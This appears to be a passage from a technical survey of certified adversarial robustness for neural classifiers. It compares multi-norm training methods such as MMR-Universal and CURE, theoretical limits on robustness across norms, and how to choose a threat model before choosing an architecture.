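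It also needs the gradient bounds, not just the two radii. If a verifier has shown only that both balls are safe, the network could still fail at the nearest point outside them. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, prove that the ℓ2 distance to this point is

√(r∞² + (r1 − r∞)²/(d − 1)).

In the example, this is 0.036, barely more than 0.031. The point changes one pixel value by 8/255 and spreads the rest of the ℓ1 budget evenly over the other 3,071.

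### The convex hull of two balls

An affine classifier, whose score is a linear function plus a constant, cannot fail at that point. Its decision boundary is a hyperplane, so the points on each side form a half-space. A half-space that contains both balls also contains their convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of their points.

Croce and Hein calculate the largest ℓ2 ball that fits inside the hull. Its radius is

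r1 / √(r1/r∞ − α + α²),

where α is the fractional part of r1/r∞. If r1/r∞ is a whole number, α is 0 and the radius is exactly √(r1·r∞). In the example the ratio is 31.875, and the formula gives 0.1774 where the geometric mean gives 0.1771. A similar formula covers every ℓp norm between ℓ1 and ℓ∞, again without d.

The theorem does not hold for every classifier. A ReLU network is affine only within polytopes, flat-sided regions of the input space in which no neuron switches on or off. The version for networks therefore uses, in each norm, the smaller of the distances to the nearest border of the polytope and to the nearest decision boundary. It gives a useful radius only if the polytope around the image is large.

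Croce and Hein designed a training penalty, MMR-Universal, to enlarge the polytopes. For each training image, it penalises the nearest polytope borders and decision boundaries if they are closer than a target distance in ℓ1 or ℓ∞. It has no ℓ2 term. They set the ℓ2 test radii slightly below the values from the hull theorem, for example 0.1 instead of 0.125 on CIFAR-10. They then certified the networks with two existing verifiers, because these can also check inputs beyond the polytope's borders.

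The table gives accuracies in per cent. The last column shows the best union certified accuracy among the other training methods that Croce and Hein tested. All but one of those methods target a single norm or none.

| Dataset | Radii in ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | Clean | Under attack, union | Certified, union | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1, 0.3, 0.1 | 97.0 | 87.6 | 79.2 | 0.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1, 0.3, 0.1 | 81.4 | 56.5 | 47.1 | 13.2 |
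| German traffic signs | 3, 0.2, 4/255 | 84.0 | 48.4 | 47.6 | 19.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2, 0.1, 2/255 | 53.0 | 36.2 | 35.4 | 2.0 |

On CIFAR-10, the attacks and certificates together leave fewer than 1% of images undecided, so tighter verification could hardly improve the result. The main drawback is lower clean accuracy than that of an undefended network of the same kind, which reached 76.7%.

### CURE: training for two norms and verifying in three

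*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) introduced CURE, a family of training methods for larger radii. The paper trains ordinary seven-layer convolutional networks with interval bounds, then runs the verifier α,β-CROWN separately for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Because no certificate is converted from another norm, a √d conversion factor cannot explain a low certified result. A loose verifier bound can explain one, since a failed verification does not prove that an adversarial example exists.

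Their baseline for ℓ∞ is SABR, and for ℓ2 they adapted its small-box method: training follows the ℓ2 gradient to an adversarial example and propagates a very small box from there. The CURE methods combine the two losses:

- Joint adds them.
- Max uses whichever is larger for each image.
- Random applies one loss to half of each batch and the other loss to the rest.
- Scratch adds two further techniques to Max, bound alignment and gradient projection.
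- Finetune starts from a finished ℓ∞ network and trains it with bound alignment for a fifth as many epochs as Scratch.

None of them trains against ℓ1. The results below are for CIFAR-10, in per cent, at radii of 8/255 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 1.0 in ℓ1.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 51.8 | 36.3 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| ℓ2 only | 78.6 | 0.0 | 56.5 | 75.8 | 0.0 |
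| Joint | 51.3 | 23.9 | 34.0 | 38.6 | 21.4 |
| Max | 51.5 | 33.9 | 19.5 | 21.6 | 16.8 |
| Random | 53.0 | 28.9 | 28.0 | 34.6 | 24.0 |
| Scratch | 49.5 | 34.2 | 28.1 | 32.0 | 26.3 |
| Finetune | 40.2 | 30.2 | 30.8 | 34.8 | 29.3 |

A network trained for one norm has almost no certified robustness in the other. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ radii are those in the worked example, where their geometric mean was 0.177, so certifying an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 is a separate and much harder requirement.

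Finetune has the highest union accuracy, but it loses 11.6 points of clean accuracy and 6.1 points of ℓ∞ certified accuracy compared with ℓ∞ training. Compared with ℓ2 training, it loses 25.7 points of ℓ2 certified accuracy. Scratch loses only about two points each of clean and ℓ∞ certified accuracy compared with ℓ∞ training, but its union accuracy is three points below Finetune's. For every CURE method, union accuracy is at most four points below the lowest single-norm accuracy. Most images certified in the weakest norm are therefore also certified in the other two, so that norm largely determines union accuracy.

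### How bound alignment works

Jiang and colleagues start by writing the union error for two norms as the error in one norm plus the share of images that are robust in that norm but not in the other. If half the images were robust only in ℓ∞ and the other half only in ℓ2, the union accuracy would be zero. Training should therefore make the same images robust in both norms.

For each image, interval propagation gives a gap for every rival class, equal to the rival's highest possible score minus the correct class's lowest possible score. The image is safe if all the gaps are negative. Training computes one list of gaps for the ℓ∞ perturbation and another for the ℓ2 perturbation, and turns each list into a probability distribution over the classes. Bound alignment then penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. It applies this penalty only to images that the interval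 bounds already certify in one norm, to leave out images that are too hard to certify.

Gradient projection compares the weight updates from an epoch of ordinary training and an epoch of certified training, both started from the same weights. In each layer where the two updates point in similar directions, it mixes part of the ordinary update into the certified one. On CIFAR-10 at the larger radii, adding bound alignment to Max raised union accuracy from 16.8% to 23.6%, and adding gradient projection raised it to 26.3%.

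### Other datasets and smaller radii

The next table gives union certified accuracy in per cent, with the best CURE method in parentheses.

| Dataset | Radii in ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1 | ℓ∞ training | ℓ2 training | Best CURE result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1, 0.5, 1.0 | 94.9 | 2.6 | 97.5 (Scratch) |
| MNIST | 0.3, 1.0, 2.0 | 38.5 | 0.0 | 70.5 (Scratch) |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255, 0.25, 0.5 | 60.3 | 5.8 | 61.2 (Scratch) |
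| CIFAR-10 | 8/255, 0.5, 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 29.3 (Finetune) |
| CIFAR-100 | 2/255, 0.25, 0.5 | 14.8 | 2.4 | 30.4 (Scratch) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1/255, 36/255, 72/255 | 12.9 | 2.9 | 23.5 (Random) |

At the smaller CIFAR-10 radii, ℓ∞ training alone does almost as well as CURE, which certifies only nine more of the 1,000 images the verifier checked. The ℓ∞-trained network certifies 67.3% in ℓ2 and 75.9% in ℓ1, so ℓ∞ is the limiting norm. Joint training does worse than ℓ∞ training, at 56.2%. The relative sizes of the balls do not explain why ℓ∞ training transfers so much better at these radii than at the larger ones, because the ℓ2 radius is 32 times the ℓ∞ radius here and only 16 times at the larger setting.

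On MNIST at the larger radii, the ℓ∞ network certifies 92.1% in ℓ∞ but only 38.9% in ℓ1. Scratch raises the ℓ1 figure to 71.5%, but lowers the ℓ∞ figure by 2.7 points and clean accuracy by 0.7.

Multi-norm training does not always reduce single-norm accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, Random certifies 25.9% of images in ℓ∞, against 19.4% for training for ℓ∞ alone, and it is also more accurate on clean images. These figures come from 170 images, so the gap between Random and Scratch in the union is two images. The ℓ∞ baseline also looks weak, since AD-CERT certifies 28.19% of Tiny-ImageNet images at the same radius. When Kaulen and colleagues retuned the main interval-bound methods, including SABR, the advances of recent years shrank considerably. Careful tuning might therefore remove some of CURE's smaller gains, but it is very unlikely to remove the rise from 3.5% to 29.3%.

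The figures in the CURE paper's abstract, 32.0% on MNIST, 25.8% on CIFAR-10 and 10.6% on Tiny-ImageNet, are gains in percentage points over ℓ∞ training, although the abstract describes an improvement "to" these values. The tables above give the absolute levels.

### Rotations and patches

Jiang and colleagues also certified the networks against changes that training had not covered. They tested three sets of changes on CIFAR-10: rotations of up to 10 degrees, small rotations combined with shearing, and a mixture of slight scaling, rotation, contrast and brightness changes. Joint did best on average, with 34.9% certified, against 32.9% for Scratch, 28.1% for ℓ∞ training and 12.2% for ℓ2 training. The ℓ2 network certified the most for plain rotation, 36.6%, but nothing in the other two sets.

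On MNIST the average rose only from 63.4% to 64.0%, and Max and Random fell below the ℓ∞ baseline. Transfer in the opposite direction was poor. CIFAR-10 networks given certified training against geometric changes reached at most 21.5% union accuracy at the smaller radii, compared with 61.2% for Scratch.

A patch attack can replace a 2 × 2 block of pixels with any values, so it resembles an ℓ1 attack more than an ℓ∞ attack. On MNIST, Scratch certified 77.4% of the images against such patches, compared with 68.9% for ℓ∞ training. On CIFAR-10, neither single-norm network certified any images. Random certified 16.0% and Scratch 10.1%, but Joint and Max certified at most 0.2%, so training for two norms does not reliably protect against patches.

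### Data on which ℓ1 and ℓ∞ robustness exclude each other

With better training, could one network match the best single-norm results in every norm? Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that for some data it could not. Their example resembles Problem C from the third section, with random noise added, and has four premises:

1. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability.
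2. One strong feature, x0, equals y with a fixed probability of at least one half, and −y otherwise.
3. Each of d weak features is an independent Gaussian with variance 1 and mean yη, where η = c/√d for a constant c.
4. The ℓ∞ attacker may change every feature by 2η, and the ℓ1 attacker has a total budget of 2.

A classifier can perform well using either kind of feature. With c = 2 and d = 3,072, the sign of the sum of the weak features is correct 97.7% of the time, although η is only 0.036. This classifier withstands ℓ1 perturbations of up to about 111 on average, but shifting every weak feature by 0.072 defeats it. A classifier that uses only the sign of x0 withstands any ℓ∞ perturbation below 1, but an ℓ1 attacker can defeat it by changing x0 alone.

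The proof shows that no other way of combining the features does better. When y = 1, the ℓ∞ attacker subtracts 2η from every weak feature, which gives the weak features the same distribution as in class −1, while x0 still points to class 1. When y = −1, the ℓ1 attacker reverses x0 with a perturbation of size exactly 2, so x0 again points to class 1 and the weak features to class −1. The two attacked inputs have the same distribution but opposite labels, so whenever a classifier is right about one, it is wrong about the other. The same argument holds with the labels swapped. The accuracies under the two attacks therefore sum to exactly 1, and their average is no better than guessing.

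The proof depends on all four premises, including that the features contain no other information about the label and that each attacker can completely reverse one kind of feature. It does not apply when the attackers' budgets are too small to do this.

The hull theorem needs an affine classifier, as a variant of the example shows. Tramèr and Boneh take c = 2, lower the ℓ∞ budget to 1.5η and raise the ℓ1 budget to 3. A nonlinear classifier can then keep at least 65% accuracy against an attacker who picks one of the two balls. But an attacker who may mix them can use two thirds of the ℓ∞ budget to cancel the mean of every weak feature and a third of the ℓ1 budget to set x0 to zero. This removes all information about the label, so every classifier's accuracy drops to 50% on the convex hull of the two balls.

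### Concentric spheres

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) studies two classes that lie on concentric spheres. Suppose the spheres have radii 1 and 2 in 3,072 dimensions. The ℓ2-optimal boundary is the sphere of radius 1.5, which is 0.5 from both classes.

The ℓ∞ boundary in the theorem consists of the points that are equally far from both spheres in ℓ∞. One such point is the centre of a cube that sits on top of the inner sphere and touches the outer sphere with its upper corners. Because a cube's corners are far from its centre in high dimensions, half the side of this cube is only 0.031, so the boundary passes 0.031 above the inner sphere. A classifier with this boundary therefore has an ℓ2 radius of at most 0.031 at the top of the inner sphere, where 0.5 was possible. In general, the ℓ2 radius falls as 1/√d.

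Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's example doesn't fully support their conclusion that no single boundary can be optimally robust in all norms. They define a boundary's robustness as its smallest distance from the data, and by that definition the middle sphere is optimal in ℓ∞ too. Every point on it is at least 0.5 from the data in ℓ2, so it is at least 0.5/√d ≈ 0.009 away in ℓ∞. No boundary can do better, because the two data spheres are only 0.018 apart in ℓ∞ along the diagonal, where all coordinates are equal. The example proves that a classifier can lose most of its ℓ2 robustness by following the ℓ∞ boundary, but not that optimal ℓ∞ robustness requires this loss.

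### How far the examples apply to images

Tramèr and Boneh caution that their distribution is much simpler than real data. No single pixel value determines what a photograph shows, so the strong feature has no direct counterpart in CIFAR-10.

Tramèr and Boneh examined an MNIST network trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.3 and found that its first layer filters out pixel values below about 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, so no permitted ℓ∞ change can push them over this threshold, but an ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can raise a few pixels well above it. The thresholding that gives ℓ∞ robustness therefore doesn't protect against ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks, which may also explain why CURE's ℓ∞ network certifies so few MNIST images in ℓ1.

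On CIFAR-10, the measured conflict between norms is moderate. With separate adversarially trained networks, Tramèr and Boneh obtained 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of size 4/255 and 66.2% under ℓ1 attacks of size 2000/255 ≈ 7.8. Without any conflict, one network could reach 66.2% against both. The best single network reached 61.1%, and 58.0% when the attacker could mix the two perturbations. For CURE at the larger radii, if ℓ∞ training sets the limit, union accuracy can be at most 36.3%, and Finetune comes within seven points of that. At the smaller radii, there is no shortfall. These gaps combine any unavoidable conflict with the limits of current training, and nobody has separated the two for real images.

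How much the norms disagree also depends on where the data lies relative to the boundary. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) compares three data distributions using the same curved boundary in the plane. For two of them, the curves of accuracy against perturbation size differ clearly between norms, while for the third they are almost identical.

Networks that weren't designed to cover several norms show a larger drop. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports attacks on ten models from RobustBench, a public collection of robust classifiers. Their accuracy under attack was on average 23.5 points lower in the worst norm than in ℓ∞, and the ℓ∞-trained models were consistently weakest against ℓ1 attacks. This drop measures what single-norm training leaves unprotected, so it doesn't show how much of the loss is unavoidable.

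### By-construction certificates in two norms

MMR-Universal and CURE need a verifier for every image, with one run per norm for a union certificate, so their certificates are not by-construction. No one seems to have published a by-construction network with useful radii in two norms. Networks such as BRONet, from Lai and colleagues, have a margin formula only for ℓ2. Feature-convex classifiers have a formula for every norm but protect only one class. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) gives exact ℓ2 and ℓ∞ radii from a single margin, but for a linear classifier on a linear projection of the image.

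A suitable architecture is nevertheless easy to write down. Place one linear layer in front of an ℓ∞-distance network, and require that the absolute values in each row sum to at most 1 and that no entry exceeds 1/k in size. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε then changes each output of this layer by at most ε, and an ℓ1 perturbation of size ε changes it by at most ε/k. The rest of the network is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, so a margin of m gives

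r∞ = m/2, r2 = √k · m/2, r1 = k · m/2.

With k = 32 and a margin of 16/255, these radii are 8/255, 0.177 and 1.0, the values in the worked example.

Keeping the margin is difficult because each row has to spread its weight over at least 32 inputs to use its full budget, so the layer shrinks any detail that affects only a few pixel values. This should matter less in photographs, where neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, but only training such a network would show how much accuracy remains.

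### Why two single-norm networks do not add up

Another idea is to combine an ℓ∞-native network with an ℓ2-native one. Even if both certify an image, each in its own norm, the pair does not necessarily cover the union, because the certificates concern two different functions and the combined system needs a rule for choosing between them. Tramèr and Boneh warn that a combination of two classifiers, each robust to one type of perturbation, may be robust to neither.

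Averaging the scores of the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ networks weakens the ℓ∞ certificate. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation can change each score of the ℓ2 network by up to 55.4 times the perturbation's ℓ∞ size, and each score of the ℓ∞ network by up to 1 times that ℓ∞ size. The average can therefore change by up to 28.2 times the ℓ∞ size, so the margin formula must divide by 56.4 instead of 2.

A cascade tries the networks in order and returns the first certified prediction. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) proves that certificates from such a system can be false. Suppose the ℓ∞ network comes first and counts a prediction as certified if its radius is at least 8/255. At one image it predicts "cat" with a radius of 10/255, so the cascade certifies "cat". At a second image, an ℓ∞ distance of 5/255 away, it still predicts "cat", but the radius may have fallen to 5/255. The cascade then moves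 on to the ℓ2 network, which may certify "dog". The cascade's output has then changed within the ball certified around the first image, although each network's own certificate is valid.

Routing has the same weakness. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) sends each input to a mixture of expert networks and raises union accuracy to 18.23% on CIFAR-100, from 15.86% for the better of two earlier methods, and to 39.65% on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, from 37.52%. These figures measure accuracy under attack, not certified accuracy. A certificate would also have to prove that no permitted perturbation can make the router choose a different expert that gives a wrong answer.

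A system can give a valid but weaker guarantee by returning a class only if both networks predict it and abstaining otherwise. Suppose the ℓ∞ network is correct throughout an ℓ∞ ball around an image and the ℓ2 network is correct throughout an ℓ2 ball around the same image. At every point in either ball, at least one network predicts the right class, so the system never returns a wrong one. An attacker can still force it to abstain, which may be acceptable where a person can check the image but useless where the system has to act immediately.

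## How should a threat model be chosen before an architecture?

An architecture's native norm largely determines which input changes it can certify against, so a designer should know which changes matter before choosing an architecture. In published work, teams often build a network for one norm first and then report radii in that norm. A safer order has four steps.

1. Write down the set of input changes that must not alter the prediction.
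2. Compute the largest ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norm of any change in the set.
3. Compare each of these numbers with the radii that current architectures certify.
4. Choose the architecture that covers the set with the highest certified accuracy. If none covers it, look for a certificate made for that set.

### What can the attacker change?

The first step concerns the application, and no norm appears in it yet. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, distinguish five degrees of freedom that an attacker may have:

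- Indistinguishable perturbation: the attacker receives an ordinary input and may change it only in ways that nobody can detect.
- Content-preserving perturbation: the attacker receives an ordinary input and may change it visibly, as long as the content survives. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film it off a screen, because the viewers will put up with that.
- Non-suspicious input: the attacker may submit anything that looks genuine to a person.
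- Content-constrained input: the attacker may submit anything that carries a certain payload, such as an advertisement in a spam email.
- Unconstrained input: the attacker may submit anything at all, like a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition.

A certified radius limits an attacker who has to start from a given input. It does little against a spammer who writes each message from scratch, because there is no original message to measure from. Disturbances without an attacker, such as rounding or sensor noise, also start from a given input, and the same four steps apply to them.

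### Five changes to a small photograph

A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1. The table gives the largest norms for five kinds of change to such an image. For comparison, the first row gives the largest radii from the earlier sections: 4 for a deterministic ℓ1 method, 108/255 for ℓ2-Lipschitz networks and 8/255 for ℓ∞-native ones.

| Change | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Covered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
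| Radii for comparison | 4 | 0.424 | 0.031 | – |
| Rounding every value by up to half a grey level | 6.0 | 0.109 | 0.002 | ℓ2 or ℓ∞ networks |
| Brightening every value by 0.02 | 61 | 1.11 | 0.02 | ℓ∞ networks |
| Changing one pixel fully, in all three channels | 3 | 1.73 | 1 | ℓ1 certificates |
| Replacing a 5 × 5 patch | 75 | 8.7 | 1 | a dedicated certificate |
| Slightly rotating or shifting the image | over 250 | over 15.8 | over 0.87 | a dedicated certificate |

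The best norm to build for can differ from the one that most naturally describes a change. Rounding is naturally an ℓ∞ limit because it bounds the change to each value separately, but an ℓ2 network is the better by-construction choice for it. Rounding's ℓ2 length of 0.109 is within the customary radius of 36/255 ≈ 0.141, at which LipNeXt, trained without generated data, certifies 71.2% of CIFAR-10 images. The SortNet trained for an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 classifies only 67.72% of the unperturbed images correctly, so it cannot certify more than that at any radius.

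For the brightness shift, ℓ∞ is instead the better choice. The shift's ℓ2 length is more than twice the largest radius in the ℓ2 tables, but its ℓ∞ size is 5.1 grey levels, within the radius of 8 grey levels (8/255) at which SortNet reaches 40.39% certified accuracy.

But an ℓ∞ ball covers far more than brightness shifts, which have only one degree of freedom. If the first layer subtracts the image's average value from every entry, it removes a uniform shift, provided no value is clipped at 0 or 1. This subtraction is an orthogonal projection, so it never increases an ℓ2 distance, and an ℓ2-Lipschitz network can include it without raising its Lipschitz bound. It can almost double an ℓ∞ distance, however. Raising one value by ε and lowering all the others by ε moves the average by almost −ε, so the raised value ends up nearly 2ε higher after the subtraction.

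Fully changing one pixel is a perturbation of ℓ∞ size 1, and no network can certify images from more than one class at that radius. Every image is within 0.5 of uniform mid-grey in ℓ∞, so all certified balls with a radius above 0.5 contain the same grey image and must share its class. An ℓ1 radius of 4 covers the change if the attacker can alter only one pixel.

A dedicated patch certificate can let the 75 values inside the patch range from 0 to 1, hold the rest fixed, and bound the scores. It has to repeat this for all 28 × 28 = 784 positions, which takes more computation than a single forward pass, but the set it covers is far smaller than an ℓ2 ball of radius 8.7.

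The last row uses ℓ2 and ℓ∞ figures from *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) for two slightly transformed images, one of a dog and one of a horse. The ℓ1 figure follows from the ℓ2 figure because no entry exceeds 1, so the ℓ1 norm is at least the square of the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ2 length is 37 times the largest radius in the tables. A certificate designed for such transformations would bound the rotation angle or the shift instead of the pixel changes.

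If several changes can happen at once, their sizes add up. Rounding and brightening together can reach 0.022 in ℓ∞ and 1.22 in ℓ2. If only one can happen at a time, the larger of their individual sizes is enough.

The fourth step also has to account for accuracy on ordinary inputs. Suppose a share q of inputs is under attack. A robust network makes fewer errors overall than an undefended one only if

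q > (clean accuracy lost) / (clean accuracy lost + attacked accuracy gained).

Croce and Hein's multi-norm CIFAR-10 network loses 23.7 points of clean accuracy and guarantees 35.4% accuracy under attack. If the undefended network always fails under attack, the two networks break even when about 40% of inputs are attacked. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison for a network with empirical defences, where the break-even point is 7.1%. A lower threshold can be justified in applications where an error under attack does far more harm than an ordinary error.

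### Which norm makes a good default?

ℓ∞ is the natural choice when each reading has its own tolerance. A datasheet that promises an error of at most 0.1 degrees for every thermometer describes an ℓ∞ ball exactly, including the worst case in which all the thermometers are off by 0.1 at once. Rounding and compression limits often have this form too.

ℓ2 is a limit on energy, which suits interference from a transmitter of bounded power. It also has a mathematical advantage: any orthogonal change of coordinates preserves it, so a radius means the same whether one describes an image by its pixels or by its frequencies. And it fits random noise well. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one grey level has an ℓ2 length very close to √3,072/255 ≈ 0.217 on a CIFAR-10 image, within the usual radius of 72/255. Its largest single entry is almost always between three and five grey levels, so an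 ℓ∞ certificate would need a radius of up to 5/255 for the same noise.

ℓ1 suits an attacker with a total budget, who can spend it on a few coordinates. It is the least developed of the three. According to Jiang and colleagues, ℓ1 certification has looser bounds, higher costs and less mature tools than ℓ2 or ℓ∞ certification.

None of these arguments makes one norm right for images in general, and researchers have often chosen norms out of habit. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers, 27 of which used pixel norms in attacks. It reports that half of these 27 did so because other papers had, and that another fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception.

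### Inputs that are not images

Unlike pixels, the features in tabular data may have different units. In a loan application with age in years and income in dollars, a radius of 5 would allow a change of five years or five dollars. A weighted norm solves this. If feature i may change by up to tᵢ, the designer divides each feature by its tᵢ, and the permitted box becomes the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 on the rescaled inputs. A feature that nobody can change should be left out of the ball, so there is no need to limit how steeply the network's output varies with it.

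The choice of norm matters much less with few features. To cover the same box, an ℓ2 network needs a radius √10 ≈ 3.2 times the box's half-width for ten rescaled features, compared with 55 times for a small photograph. The same applies to control systems with a handful of sensors.

Errors may also be correlated. Two thermometers in the same room may both read too high because of sunlight, but they are unlikely to differ by much. If the errors have covariance matrix Σ, the set δᵀΣ⁻¹δ ≤ r² is an ellipsoid, and multiplying the inputs by Σ^(−1/2) turns it into a Euclidean ball of radius r. An ℓ2-Lipschitz network applied after this multiplication certifies the ellipsoid without loss from norm mismatch.

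A threat model is harder to choose for text. A language model turns each token into an embedding vector, and a certificate can cover a ball around that vector. But an attacker replaces words, so the ball helps only if it contains the embeddings of the replacements. Brau and colleagues define robustness for an arbitrary distance and describe an alternative by Abad Rocamora and co-workers. This method bounds each layer's Lipschitz constant with respect to an extension of the Levenshtein distance, which counts insertions, deletions and substitutions. One forward pass then gives a radius as a number of edits, which is much closer to what an attacker does.

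### Real attackers do not stay inside a ball

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product or service whose attackers would need to make inputs that people can't distinguish from the originals, and found no compelling one. In the common example, an attacker subtly alters a stop sign to fool a self-driving car, but putting a bag over the sign or knocking it down works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning.

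Their test used the strongest MNIST defence of the time, which Madry and co-workers had trained against ℓ∞ changes of 0.3. The attack altered only the background, defined as all pixels more than two steps from a bright one. The digits stayed perfectly readable, but the network classified none of them correctly. A second attack, which needed no access to the network's weights, drew randomly oriented lines across the image and caused an error after a median of six tries. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports that, on photographs too, networks hardened against ℓ∞ changes still fail under small rotations and shifts.

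An attacker who can choose which images to submit may not need to perturb them. When trained for perturbations of up to 8/255, SortNet misclassifies about 45% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images, so such an attacker would find an error about every second attempt. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack and argue that a defence that raises error on unperturbed inputs makes a system less secure against it.

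Norms are also a poor measure of what people see. The rotated images show that a change with a large norm may not be visible. Sharif and colleagues tested whether a change with a small norm can alter what people see. They asked 399 participants to label original images, images altered to fool only a network, or images altered to fool people too, all within distances that earlier papers had used. When about 4% of the pixels in a digit were changed, people labelled it correctly only 3% of the time. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* found that no pixel p-norm fits human perception, and neither do three common alternatives, including distances between a deep network's internal features. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) adds that removing a few important edges can change what an image shows, even though the norm of the change is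 small.

### A radius can also be too large

Enlarging the ball to cover more attacks fails for the background changes. Gilmer and colleagues note that a ball large enough to contain them would also contain digits of other classes. A network certified on that ball would have to assign the same label to digits of different classes.

Suppose the smallest change that turns a 3 into a 5 has size ε\*, and some harmless change to the 3, such as a shift, is larger than ε\*. If the certified radius around the 3 is below ε\*, the network may still misclassify the shifted 3. If the radius is above ε\*, the network must label the 5 as a 3, an error that Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call excessive invariance in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. No radius rules out both errors, and the same problem arises with any distance under which some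 harmless change is larger than a real change of class.

The demonstration used 100 MNIST test digits. An automated search took training images of other classes, rotated and shifted them slightly, and used the closest match to alter the original within the permitted distance. The attack counted as a success if more than 70% of human labellers gave the altered image the same new label. People also made some of the changes by hand.

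| ℓ∞ limit | Human label changed, automated | Human label changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One network had certificates for 87% of the test set at a radius of 0.4. It agreed with the human labellers on 60% of the automatically generated examples and on 12% of those made by hand, which is about chance level. The certificates were valid but guaranteed the wrong answer. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already found that MNIST networks trained for norm-bounded robustness handle such examples worse than ordinary networks.

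The result also affects the standard MNIST benchmark at radius 0.3. AD-CERT certifies 93.98% of the test digits there, which leaves about 6% without a certificate. If people see a different digit somewhere inside the ball for 21% of the images, then for at least 15% the certificate guarantees that AD-CERT misclassifies an image in the ball. The sample of 100 makes this a rough figure, but the last few points of certified accuracy at this radius are not worth pursuing.

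Certified radii for photographs are not near this limit yet. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, at an ℓ2 distance of 19, while the largest ImageNet radius in LipNeXt's results is 1. Smaller changes may also alter the class, so 19 is not a safe radius. Tramèr and colleagues expect the problem to appear in other vision tasks once networks become strongly robust on them.

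### What defenders of ℓp certificates reply

In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) concede that the norm-bounded attacker is both too weak, because real attackers have other options, and too strong, because few attackers control every input value. They also acknowledge that practitioners have not widely adopted certified defences.

Their main argument is that robustness in a small ball is a minimum requirement. An attacker who can make large changes can also make small ones, so a network that fails on invisible noise is not safe against anyone with control over its inputs. This is a good reason to certify a small ball, but not to prefer ℓ2 to ℓ∞ or to increase the radius for its own sake.

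They also argue that ℓp methods are the foundation for other certificates. The rotated versions of an image do not form an ℓp ball, but the rotation angle lies in an interval, and a verifier can bound the scores over that interval. This is the dedicated certificate in the last row of the first table. The mathematics carries over, but a pixel certificate alone proves nothing about a rotation.

A learned perceptual distance could replace the norms, but such distances can themselves be attacked. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) bounds attacks with LPIPS, the learned distance that Voráček and Hein used for their prototypes. In its best version, LPIPS had a correlation of 0.94 with how people perceived the adversarial examples in the study. Mangal and colleagues object that an attacker can fool the classifier and the learned distance at the same time, so that the certificate no longer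 guarantees what it should. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) supports this objection, finding that changes too small for people to notice often reverse the similarity rankings these distances produce. Tramèr and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that finding a distance that always ranks images of the same class as closer is as hard as solving the classification task, because a nearest-neighbour classifier using it would make no mistakes.

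The strongest reply is that certification provides guarantees that testing does not. Mangal and colleagues prove that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under every attack within the norm limit, including attacks not yet invented. A system can also compute a certificate for each input it receives and refuse to answer when there is none. If an attacker made the input by moving a clean image less than the input's certified radius, the prediction is the same as for the clean image.

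But the lower bound assumes that the true class does not change within the radius, and the altered digits violate this assumption at 0.3 and 0.4. Excessive invariance therefore limits the radii at which the theorem should be applied, but does not refute it. The procedure should include checking the chosen ball for real changes of class before training. A simple test is to look for pairs of training images from different classes that are less than two radii apart, and then have people label images near the edge of the ball.

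### How to read a claim of generality

Papers increasingly describe their certificates as general, flexible or universal. Five questions help to establish what such a claim covers:

1. What is the native norm, if there is one?
2. What is the certified radius in each norm that the claim mentions?
3. Did the authors compute each radius directly or convert it from another norm?
4. Are the same inputs certified in all the norms, or does each norm have its own list?
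5. Were the tests beyond ℓp norms proofs or attacks?

CURE, from Jiang and colleagues, does well on most of them. It uses ordinary convolutional networks, which have no native norm. The paper states a radius for every norm, uses a verifier instead of converting between norms, and reports union accuracy. The results for rotations and 2 × 2 patches are also proofs, produced by verifiers made for those changes.

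For text, Jiang and colleagues applied CURE to BERT, a language model, on SST-2, a dataset for classifying the sentiment of sentences. Certifying a model of that size is not currently feasible, as they acknowledge, so they ran two word-substitution attacks instead. CURE's Scratch method kept 28.4% and 17.6% accuracy, against 16.8% and 9.4% for ℓ∞ training. This is evidence of better resistance to those two attacks, but a stronger attack could lower all four figures.

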